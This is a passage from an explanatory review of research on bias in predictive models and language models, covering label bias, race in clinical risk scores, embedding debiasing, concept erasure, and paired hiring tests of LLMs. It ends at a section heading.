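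Marginalisation scores both the male and female versions of every application and averages the results. It also passes the paired test automatically, but it can remove a bias that should have been kept. In this experiment, the model's baseline preference for women seems to have made up for information missing from the embeddings. Averaging removed that preference, which penalised women.

The researchers' own method starts with no features and adds only those that matter for the decision. They worked with admissions staff to write a rubric of 396 measures, of which 335 come from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. The measures include grades in particular subjects, the strength of a recommender's endorsement and years of work in each sector. A language model extracted them from every application, and an ordinary regression then learned a weight for each.

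| Method | AUC for predicting gender | Bias in the paired test | Admitted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 99.6% | Grows with the bias in the labels | Almost no women at b = 2.5, with falling quality |
| Orthogonalisation | Not reported | Moderate | Lower true scores than with the rubric |
| Redaction | 81.3% | None, by design | Lower true scores and fewer women than with the rubric |
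| Marginalisation | Not reported | None, by design | Generally the best of the older methods, but with far fewer women and weaker academic records than with the rubric |
| Rubric | 61.7% | Almost none | Highest true scores and best gender balance |

The rubric models kept their lead at every level of bias. They also did well when the researchers judged the admitted classes by earlier grades and standardised test scores, though they were not always best. The pattern held with other types of regression, with a second embedding model and with a bias against non-white applicants. When the researchers used random subsets of the features, bias stayed near zero even with a tenth of the features, but class quality rose as they added more.

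The comparison probably favours the rubric, because the researchers built it from the officers' own scoring guide, revised it when its results differed sharply from the officers' judgement, and then treated the officers' scores as the truth. A more convincing check used students who had enrolled in 2024. The researchers took these students' first-year grades in core quantitative courses as the truth and added a bias to those grades. The rubric models again picked stronger students than the embeddings did, and the gender mix changed much less as the bias grew. This check covers only students the programme had already admitted.

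A rubric also does not protect against bias in how past decision-makers valued a legitimate qualification. The researchers tested this by adding points for applicants with degrees in business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and subtracting points from everyone else. The rubric models still passed the paired test and admitted more women than the models using embeddings did. But the rubric includes degree subject, so the models learned to overvalue those degrees. As the bonus grew, the quality of the admitted class fell, eventually below that of the class chosen with embeddings. Limiting a model to job-related features can also fail in practice. The models built by pymetrics used only gameplay and still had adverse impact in some jobs.

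### Why less information can give better predictions

Isley and colleagues also trained a model on the rubric and the embeddings together. It predicted the biased scores better than the rubric alone did, but the true scores worse. This is surprising, because more information should not make an ideal prediction less accurate. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel had already worked out when more information does reduce accuracy, in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024).

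The main example is the use of arrest records to predict crime. Suppose the police make an arrest for half of all offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in another. If one person from each neighbourhood has two past arrests, the person in the more heavily policed area probably committed about four offences and the other about eight. Suppose also that people like them commit six offences on average in both areas, and that people tend to move halfway towards the average over time.

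| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated past offences | 4 | 8 |
| Expected future offences | 5 | 7 |
| Expected future arrests | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Suppose two people have the same record of past arrests, but the first lives in a neighbourhood where arrests are more likely. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will rate the first person as the greater risk. That person is more likely to be arrested, but not more likely to commit a crime. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, which is closer to their actual risk of committing a crime.

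The general rule compares a full model, which uses all the features, with a reduced model that leaves some out. If both predict the recorded label as well as their features allow, then

full model's error − reduced model's error = A − 2C,

where both errors are average squared errors in predicting the true outcome. A is the amount by which the extra features improve predictions of the recorded label, and it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the full model's predictions and the true outcome among people who are alike on the remaining features. It is positive if the extra features move predictions in the right direction and negative if they move them in the wrong one.

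If the extra features are unrelated to the true outcome, C is 0, and the features worsen predictions of that outcome by exactly as much as they improve predictions of the label. A developer who tests the model on recorded labels will see only the improvement. A feature can be worth dropping even when C is positive, if C is less than half of A. But if the label errors are just random noise, extra features generally help, so imperfect labels alone are not a reason to delete features.

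Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the rule to 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, while including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The data cannot show which is true, so the result shows what a developer needs to find out but does not settle whether courts should use neighbourhoods.

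Their second case is stronger because it includes a better measure of the true outcome. They used a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the health-care cost algorithm. A full model predicted future costs from 150 features, and a reduced model used 128, leaving out past costs, race, sex and age. At every programme size they tried, the reduced model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. Both models predicted the same flawed label, so a developer who cannot obtain a better label may still improve results by choosing features more carefully.

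Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues fit this account. The researchers repeatedly removed the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute. As the attribute became harder to infer, false labels widened the gap between groups less.

### When removing race harms the disadvantaged group

Medicine has been debating the same question, because many clinical formulas include the patient's race and hospitals have been removing it. *Race, ethnicity, and considerations for data collection and analysis in research studies* argues that doctors should avoid race-adjusted tools because they treat a social category as a biological one. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, replies that predicting a patient's risk requires only a statistical association, whatever its cause. He argues that leaving out race makes patients worse off whenever knowing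 their race would change which treatment is best for them.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, identified one way removing race can do harm. They studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States. Doctors rely on family history to predict this cancer, but the records were probably less complete for Black participants. Black participants were more likely to answer "don't know" and less likely to report a family history, even though they had more cancer themselves. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

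A model that does not use race has to give family history the same weight for everyone, so it treats a blank record as equally reassuring for all patients. For a Black patient, however, a blank record may mean only that nobody asked or that the patient did not know. The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Adding race, and letting the weight on family history differ by race, raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%, compared with 69.1% of the whole sample. Most of the benefit came from estimating each group's level of risk more accurately, since the model's ability to rank patients hardly changed, with the AUC among Black participants rising from 0.608 to 0.611.

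*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) is often cited for the same conclusion, but its results are more mixed. This earlier study followed 4,230 patients after surgery in Southern California. Its model without race was well calibrated overall, but it predicted too little risk for high-risk Black patients and too much for low-risk ones. Adding race largely fixed this. The table shows the results of flagging everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%. Net benefit weighs the recurrences caught against unnecessary follow-up, as a percentage of the best possible result.

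| Group | Recurrences missed, without / with race | False positive rate, without / with race | Net benefit, without / with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7% / 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5% / 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2% / 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7% / 67.5% |

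Adding race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group but increased false alarms, and the net benefit for Black patients was slightly lower. About 76 of the 554 Black patients had a recurrence within three years, so the drop in missed recurrences from 8.3% to 7.0% amounts to roughly one person. Khor and colleagues correctly conclude that including race improved fairness on several measures, but their data are weak evidence that it would have improved Black patients' care.

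Later work on breast cancer found a much larger effect. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) used data on 931,186 women to refit a risk model after removing race. The model helps women decide how often to have mammograms and whether to have extra scans. Among women screened every year, the number of advanced cancers it predicted without race was 61% of the actual number for Black women and 128% for Asian women. With race, it predicted the right number for each group. Including race makes a model of this kind match each group's average almost automatically, so the shortfall without race is the more informative result.

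The original model rated 75.3% of the Black women who developed advanced cancer as at intermediate or high risk. Without race, that share fell to 47.5%. Among Asian women who developed advanced cancer, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7%. But the original model also gave one of these ratings to 58.5% of all Black women, and most of the women it rated this way would never have developed advanced cancer. Without race, the model gave these ratings to 24.1% of Black women. Kerlikowske and colleagues did not measure the harm from additional scans and biopsies, or whether the extra screening would have saved lives.

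Poor calibration sometimes does little harm. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found that models without race estimated diabetes risk badly for some groups, even when they included family history and other factors. But adding race had an average benefit of only about $1.50 per person, assuming a screening test costs $100. Most patients who received the wrong recommendation lost little, because adding race changes the decision only for people near the cut-off, where the costs and benefits of screening are almost equal.

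In other cases, removing race seems to have helped. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* reports that older kidney formulas with a race correction overestimated Black patients' kidney function and contributed to delays in adding them to transplant waiting lists. Yet Khor and colleagues cite research in which dropping race from a kidney formula led it to underestimate Black patients' function. Researchers have sometimes found other measurements that can replace race without making predictions worse for any group. For lung function, medical societies in Europe and the US endorsed formulas without race in 2023. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports estimates that this change will lead to earlier diagnosis of lung disease in Black people.

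### The label decides

Label quality explains much of the apparent conflict in this evidence. A hospital might have one model that predicts patients' costs and another that predicts cancer. In the cost study, Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so adding race to the cost model would tend to lower Black patients' scores, and they would receive less help. In the breast cancer data, Black women had more advanced cancer than the other features predicted, so adding race raised their scores towards their true risk. The hospital might reasonably leave race out of the cost model and include it in the cancer model.

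Removing a protected attribute or its proxy is most likely to help when the labels record biased decisions or unequal treatment and the feature has little connection to the true outcome beyond that bias. A job applicant's name is a clear example. Removal is most likely to hurt when the labels are reliable and the attribute carries information that the other features lack, either because the groups' risks differ or because the same entry in a record means different things in different groups. Zink and colleagues themselves warn that adjusting for race may not improve predictions if the model is trained on a biased label.

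Cancer diagnoses are better labels than hiring decisions, but they may miss cancers in patients with poor access to doctors. Zink and colleagues tried several definitions of the outcome and got similar results. In US hiring, the law generally keeps protected attributes out of the decision, so the employer has to choose which proxies to keep.

To decide which features to include, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting the true outcome for a small sample of people, even one too small to train a model. An employer could have several trained assessors re-examine a few hundred old applications with the names removed, including some that it rejected. It could then compare models with and without the suspect features against those assessments. If that is impossible, the developer can simulate the true outcome under a range of plausible assumptions and see whether the choice of features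 depends on them.

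## Correcting biases that language models learn from text

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, and the prejudice in that text lies in how people write about one another. The text therefore has no column of past decisions to reweight or relabel. Nor does it have labels that a developer could check, as an employer can check a hiring model's by asking assessors to review old applications. It usually has no column for the protected attribute, and names, colleges and dialect only imply it. The same model may also screen CVs, mark essays and summarise medical notes, so its developer cannot choose one fairness criterion and measure error rates for every use.

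### Gender as a direction

Research on this problem began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The difference between two vectors captures some relationships between words. For instance, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that in vectors trained on Google News, the difference between "man" and "woman" was also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker". They used the vectors to generate 150 analogies for "she" and "he", and ten crowd workers rated each analogy. For 29 of them, at least half the workers said the analogy reflected a gender stereotype.

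Their correction has three steps.

1. Calculate the difference between the vectors in ten pairs, such as "she" and "he", and find the single direction, g, that accounts for most of these differences.
2. For every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse", remove the part of its vector w that lies along g, which leaves w − (w · g)g, and rescale the result to its original length.
3. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along g. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

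The third step has a cost, because a lawyer can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one, and the adjusted vectors lose that distinction.

Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the bias remained. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender leanings and used an algorithm to sort their corrected vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 corrected vectors predicted the leanings of 4,000 other words with 88.9% accuracy. The correction had moved "nurse" away from "she" but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A CV-screening model could still learn to mark down CVs containing those words, much as a model without a column for sex can penalise career breaks and part-time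 work.

### Erasing a concept in two dimensions

Later methods remove a concept from the vectors that a neural network computes for whole texts. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved exactly when this succeeds against linear models, which add up weighted features. If every group has the same average vector, no linear model can predict the group better than a constant guess can, and if the averages differ, some linear model can. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

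r(v) = v − W⁺PW(v − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction that separates the groups, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Suppose a care home has 100 female and 100 male applicants, and two numbers describe each CV. The first is 1 if the style is typical of women and −1 if it is typical of men, and we assume style always matches sex. The second is 1 if the applicant has care experience and −1 if not. Since 80 of the women and 20 of the men have experience, the average vector is (1, 0.6) for women and (−1, −0.6) for men. In this example, the formula subtracts the group's average from each vector. The first number becomes 0 for everyone. The second becomes 0.4 for women with experience, −1.6 for women without it, 1.6 for men with experience and −0.4 for men without it.

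| Applicants | Number | Original vector | Second number after erasing gender | Second number after erasing gender within each experience level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women with experience | 80 | (1, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Men with experience | 20 | (−1, 1) | 1.6 | 1 |
| Women without experience | 20 | (1, −1) | −1.6 | −1 |
| Men without experience | 80 | (−1, −1) | −0.4 | −1 |

Both groups now average 0, but their selection rates can still differ. If the home interviews everyone who scores above 0, 80% of the women and 20% of the men get an interview. If it interviews only the top 10%, it picks 20 men and no women, although four-fifths of the experienced applicants are women. Anyone who knows an applicant's score and whether they have experience can still work out their sex, because men score 1.2 higher than women at each level of experience.

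He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this problem is general. When the attribute is associated with the outcome, hiding the attribute from linear models both overall and among people with the same outcome also removes the vectors' linear information about the outcome. The conflict resembles the one between demographic parity and equalised odds. He, Li and colleagues therefore propose erasing the attribute only among people with the same outcome, as in the last column. There, the vectors keep the information about experience and reveal sex only through it.

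In tests on images, ordinary erasure left the attribute detectable among examples with the same outcome in all four vision models. For chest X-rays, the erased attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. An attacker using the erased vectors did worse at guessing this than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so an overall check would have suggested that the erasure had worked. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Both kinds of erasure also protect only against linear models, so a neural network may still recover the attribute.

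### Filtering text and training on preferences

The main methods for correcting bias in today's language models apply at different stages, and which ones an organisation can use depends largely on its access to the model.

| Correction | What it changes | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered or counterfactual text | Training data | The developer, or anyone able to train the model further |
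| Preference training | The model's weights, using people's judgements of its answers | Mainly the developer |
| Instructions against bias | The prompt | Any user |
| Concept editing | The vectors the model computes as it reads | Anyone with the model's weights |

Counterfactual text repeats training examples with the identity terms swapped, so that "she is a surgeon" appears as often as "he is a surgeon". Filtering removes text that seems offensive or badly written, but it can also leave some groups under-represented. Deas and colleagues, cited in Haq and Saldías's *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), found that automatic quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove African American English. In some major datasets, the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% of documents.

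In preference training, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This has made models much less likely to express open racism. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether the training also changed what models associate with African American English. They paired 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English and put both versions into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "A person who says … tends to be". They compared the probabilities the models gave to various adjectives.

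When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in the dialect, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". In imaginary trials where a defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect users and 22.8% of standard English users. No court would decide a case this way, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about real decisions, but almost every model treated dialect users more harshly.

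Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor, GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives linked to African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0. For speakers of the dialect, it rose from −1.1 to −1.0, which could be chance. The two models may differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training. Larger models also understood the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. The researchers think this is because people recognise open racism and remove it during training, but few notice prejudice against a dialect.

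### Instructions and internal edits in hiring

An employer that uses someone else's model can at least tell it to ignore race and sex. Early tests suggested that this was enough. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) repeated such tests with real CVs, changing only the candidate's name to suggest a different race or sex. Interview rates hardly differed by race or sex when a simple prompt included any of four anti-bias instructions. Karvonen and Marks then added details to the prompt that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

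When prompts included details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Every model that became biased favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity that came from Meta's careers page, which suggests that this language was not the main cause.

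Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning did not help detect the bias. On 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the vectors inside four models with public weights. They used short artificial scenarios to find a direction u for race and another for gender, and adjusted every vector v as the model read a CV:

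v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

b is halfway between the two groups' average positions along the direction u. If those averages are 1 and 3, b is 2, and the edit sets every candidate's position to 2. Setting it to 0 instead damaged some models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using more explicit signals. Deleting names from CVs would not have removed that clue. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, three of the models lost about 1 point or less, but Gemma-3 12B fell from 73.2% to 69.5%.

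These results support internal edits much more strongly than instructions, but making the edits requires access to the model's weights, which customers of commercial models rarely have. The tests also covered only two races and two sexes, and most prompts had no detailed job description. Like other paired tests, they could not detect whether a model undervalues qualifications that are more common in one group.

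### Names and dialect in newer tests

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a larger paired test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model 24,024 pairs of applications for real US entry-level jobs, identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model answered yes or no to offering each applicant a phone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women. The table shows the differences in interview rates, in percentage points, for five of the models. Negative numbers favor Black or female applicants.

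| Model | Advantage to white names | Advantage to male names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by slightly more than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and seven favoured Black names by a margin that remained significant after a correction for testing many models. The largest gap was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap on either measure.

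Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality as their training methods improved. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one 2023 model and three successive OpenAI models, and the study did not test the effect of training. The simple prompts also included the employer's name and location but no description of its culture or instruction to be selective. Details of this kind brought bias back in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, so GPT-5.4-mini might look less neutral in actual use.

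A model that treats names neutrally may still be biased against a dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) took the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann's team and asked three models to rate them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the tweets in African American English worse, especially when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size was 52% larger when it rated the two versions side by side than when it rated each tweet alone. Recruiters who ask a model to rank candidates are in effect asking for similar comparisons, so tests that show a model one text at a time may underestimate the bias.

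Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model did in the hiring test, yet in the other study it rated African American English less favourably than standard English. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that a developer can overcorrect for obvious signals of race, such as names, while barely correcting for less obvious ones, such as dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues tried to correct this model with counterfactual training. For each pair of tweets, they trained it to give both versions the ratings it had originally given the standard English one. When it rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for about half the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. When it compared tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. In side-by-side comparisons, instructing the model to be fair often worked better, but the effect varied with the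 wording and between runs.

### Correcting only the flagged inputs

The corrections described so far apply to every input, including those the model already handles well. *FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) adds a small detector that uses the model's internal vectors to estimate how likely an input is to belong to a group on which the model performs poorly. If the estimate is high enough, the system switches on a small set of adjustments to the model's weights. The researchers train these adjustments to bring the vectors of examples from disadvantaged groups closer to those of other examples with the same label.

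Overall accuracy does not fall as long as

TPR / FPR ≥ (1 − p)/p × (majority's loss) / (minority's gain).

TPR is the share of the minority that the detector flags, FPR is the share of the majority that it wrongly flags, and p is the minority's share of the population. The gain is how much the minority's accuracy would rise if the correction applied to everyone, and the loss is how much the majority's would fall. Suppose the minority is 10% of the population and the correction would raise its accuracy by 8 points but lower the majority's by 2. The right-hand side is 9 × 2/8 = 2.25. A detector that flags 80% of the minority and 20% of the majority has a TPR/FPR ratio of 4, and it raises overall accuracy by 0.28 points, whereas correcting everyone would lower it by 1 point. The formula assumes that the correction affects flagged people in the same way as the rest of their group, which may not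 be true.

The table shows results on two standard datasets, with group labels available for training the detector.

| Data | Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photos | Uncorrected | 95.8% | 77.9% | 10.6 points |
| Celebrity photos | FairNet | 95.9% | 88.2% | 3.8 points |
| Sentence pairs | Uncorrected | 82.6% | 67.3% | 12.5 points |
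| Sentence pairs | FairNet | 82.6% | 78.5% | 4.7 points |

In a version trained with only some of the group labels, switching off the detector and correcting every input lowered overall accuracy by 1.8 points on the photos and 1.6 on the sentences, which supports correcting only the inputs that the detector flags. But the "sensitive attribute" was blond hair in the photos and negation in the sentences, so these results concern uneven performance in general and provide little evidence about discrimination.

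A third test, on detecting hate speech, did use race and gender. With BERT, a language model from 2018, successive corrections for the two attributes cut the equalised-odds gap from 20.1 to 9.8 points for race and from 12.9 to 8.2 for gender, with almost no change in accuracy. With a smaller model, the gender correction narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 13.0 to 2.0 points but widened the gap in selection rates from 7.4 to 12.9. Zhou and colleagues did not test the method on chatbots. In US hiring, a system that applies a correction when it infers someone's race would probably face the same legal objection as group thresholds. Because the correction matches people with the same recorded label, it also retains any bias in those labels.

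### Predicting the effect of a change in data

Researchers found these corrections largely by trial and error. In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that fairness researchers can measure bias in a finished model but cannot predict how a change to the training data would alter it. For example, a developer may want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in official US employment statistics. Training on images in those proportions is not enough, because models can amplify an imbalance, and no one knows which proportions would work. The problem is harder for language models because each stage of training may strengthen or weaken a bias, and the people who judge answers in preference training can add their own.

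There are exceptions in simpler settings, such as Isley and colleagues' formula for the bias a model inherits from its labels. But using that formula requires knowing how biased the labels are, and nobody can measure all the prejudices in internet text.

Biderman and colleagues also answer the objection that neural networks are too complicated for useful theory. They reply that developers can already predict a model's average error from its size and computing budget before training it, so partial theories are possible. Another objection is that people are being harmed now and cannot wait. The researchers accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but argue that these keep failing because nobody understands how the behaviour arose.

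Karvonen and Marks's results partly support this. Their instructions failed as soon as the prompt changed, as Biderman and colleagues would expect. But their internal edit, which was also applied after training, carried over from artificial scenarios to real CVs without any theory of how the bias arose. Developers can use such an edit today, though only against a bias that someone has already thought to look for.

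## What correction costs or gains in accuracy

Whether correcting a model for bias makes it less accurate depends on which labels developers use to measure accuracy. Developers often assume that correction always reduces accuracy.

On the recorded labels, a fairness constraint cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. It only shrinks the set of permitted models, so the best model that remains can at most match the best one overall. (Training rarely finds the very best model, so a constrained model can still come out ahead in a particular test.)

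The same constraint can raise accuracy when measured against true outcomes, because the model that best fits biased labels is not the one that best predicts those outcomes. In the earlier hiring example with career breaks, requiring equal selection rates raised error by almost 4 points when measured against the records but lowered it by almost 10 when measured against true qualifications. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives the conditions under which a constraint recovers the best possible rule exactly.

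### How equal opportunity can undo a bias

Suppose the best rule an employer could use hires every applicant above a certain line and nobody below it. Of the applicants above the line, 70% are qualified, as are 30% of those below it. Groups A and B each have 600 applicants, half of them above the line. The line depends on different features in each group, so a learning algorithm cannot simply apply A's rule to B.

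The records for A are accurate, but two-thirds of B's qualified applicants are missing, perhaps because they had other options and never applied.

| | Qualified | Unqualified | Share qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, above the line | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| A, below the line | 90 | 210 | 30% |
| B, above the line, in reality | 210 | 90 | 70% |
| B, above the line, in the records | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| B, below the line, in the records | 30 | 210 | 12.5% |

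For every 100 members of B who were originally above the line, the records contain about 23 qualified people and 30 unqualified ones. A learner that minimises errors on these records will therefore reject everyone in B.

Equal opportunity prevents this. The right rule hires 210 of the 300 qualified people in A, or 70%. It also hires 70% of the qualified people in B's records, 70 of 100, because the people missing from those records fell on both sides of the rule's cutoff in proportion. The right rule therefore passes even on the biased data. A rule that rejects all of B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it would pass only if it also rejected every qualified person in A.

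| Rule | Equal opportunity on the records | Error on the records | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule in both groups | Yes | 30% | 30% |
| Right rule in A, reject everyone in B | No | 28% | 40% |
| Reject everyone | Yes | 40% | 50% |
| Hire everyone | Yes | 60% | 50% |

Of the three rules that pass, the right rule has the lowest recorded error. Rules between these extremes do no better, because recorded error changes linearly between them. A developer who looked only at the records would conclude that equal opportunity lowers accuracy by 2 points, when it raises accuracy by 10.

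The constraint works here because rejecting good applicants in A is expensive. Let r be B's share of the population, η the share of people the best rule misjudges, and β the share of B's qualified people who remain in the data. Equal opportunity recovers the right rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

The first term is the accuracy lost in A by rejecting people above the line, and the second is the loss in B, which is negative if rejecting them appears to improve accuracy. In the example the sum is 0.4(1 − r) − 0.067r, which is positive as long as B is less than about 86% of the population. If B were larger, rejecting everyone in both groups would satisfy equal opportunity with the least loss of accuracy.

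Blum and Stangl proved a similar result for false labels and for data with both faults. If group B makes up at most a third of the population and the best rule misjudges fewer than a quarter of people, equal opportunity recovers that rule. This holds however severe the bias is, as long as the data still include some qualified people from B with correct labels.

### Where other corrections fall short

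Other corrections recover the right rule in fewer cases. The table assumes that conditions like the one above hold.

| Correction | Qualified people missing | Qualified people labelled unqualified | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Works | Works | Works |
| Equalised odds | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting B's positive labels | Works | Works | Can fail |

Equalised odds fails with false labels for the same reason as in the career-break example. When the right rule accepts people in B who were wrongly rejected, they count as false positives, so the constraint excludes that rule.

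Reweighting can fail when two biases cancel out in the overall share of positive labels. Suppose 100 of group B's 400 applicants are qualified, and the best rule identifies them without error. Recruiters label 50 of the qualified applicants unqualified, and 200 of the 300 unqualified applicants are missing from the data. The records then show 50 qualified applicants out of 200, which is still a quarter, the same as in group A, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of B's qualified applicants now have negative labels, and if recruiters mislabeled slightly more of them, a learner would reject all of B.

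Demographic parity fails when qualified people are missing from the data. In the first example, the right rule hires 50% of A but only 160 of the 400 people in B's records, or 40%, so it violates the constraint. Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity is inadequate for false labels too. That seems too pessimistic, because false labels remove nobody from the data. The right rule still hires half of each group, and the constraint can recover that rule if B is a small enough share of applicants. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) later derived exact conditions under which demographic parity works.

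### Assumptions, extensions and the need for data

The theorem makes strong assumptions. The two groups must have equal base rates, and the best rule must select the same share of each group, be equally accurate for both, and spread its errors evenly among the people it selects and among those it rejects. Blum and Stangl defend equal base rates as realistic in some settings, such as when groups commit an offence at similar rates but police arrest them for it at very different rates. A developer who has only arrest data cannot confirm that the underlying offence rates are equal.

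The bias must also affect all of B's qualified people equally. If recruiters mainly overlooked those below the line, the constraint would lead to too few hires in B, just as equal-opportunity thresholds would.

Sharma and Deshpande relaxed some of these conditions. Their proof starts from the fact that this kind of bias gives B's members the wrong probabilities but keeps them in the right order. If q is a person's true probability of being qualified, the records suggest a probability of

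(1 − ν)q / ((1 − c)q + c),

where ν is the share of B's qualified people with false labels, and c is the share of unqualified people who remain in the data divided by the share of qualified people who do. In the first example ν is 0 and c is 3, so 70% becomes 44%, 50% becomes 25% and 30% becomes 12.5%. An employer who knew this could restore the right rule by lowering B's threshold from 50% to 25%. Equal opportunity leads to an equivalent threshold without anyone having to measure the bias.

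With this approach, they showed that the best rule's errors can be spread unevenly, as long as its chance of misjudging any one person stays below a fixed limit under 50%. They also extended the result to any data and any type of model, if the most accurate model of that type is robust and already satisfies equal opportunity on the true outcomes. If satisfying equal opportunity lowers accuracy, the most accurate model does not satisfy it, and the theorem does not apply.

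The original theorem also assumes unlimited data. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, simulated the case of missing positives, using equalised odds as the constraint. The constrained model made the same decision as the best rule for 84% of people when trained on 300 records, 94% with 3,000, and 98% with 30,000. The model had only seven parameters, and more complex models would probably need more data.

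With 3,000 records, the constraint did more harm than good when a fifth or fewer of the minority's positives were missing. When Akpinar and colleagues gave the groups different base rates, the constrained model generally failed to recover the best rule even with 30,000 records. Their setting was unusually noisy, since even the best rule misjudged 40% of people, so an employer with cleaner data might need fewer records. Still, many employers have only a few hundred records for a job, so the theorem gives them little reason to expect a gain.

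### Gains that come from fixing the group proportions

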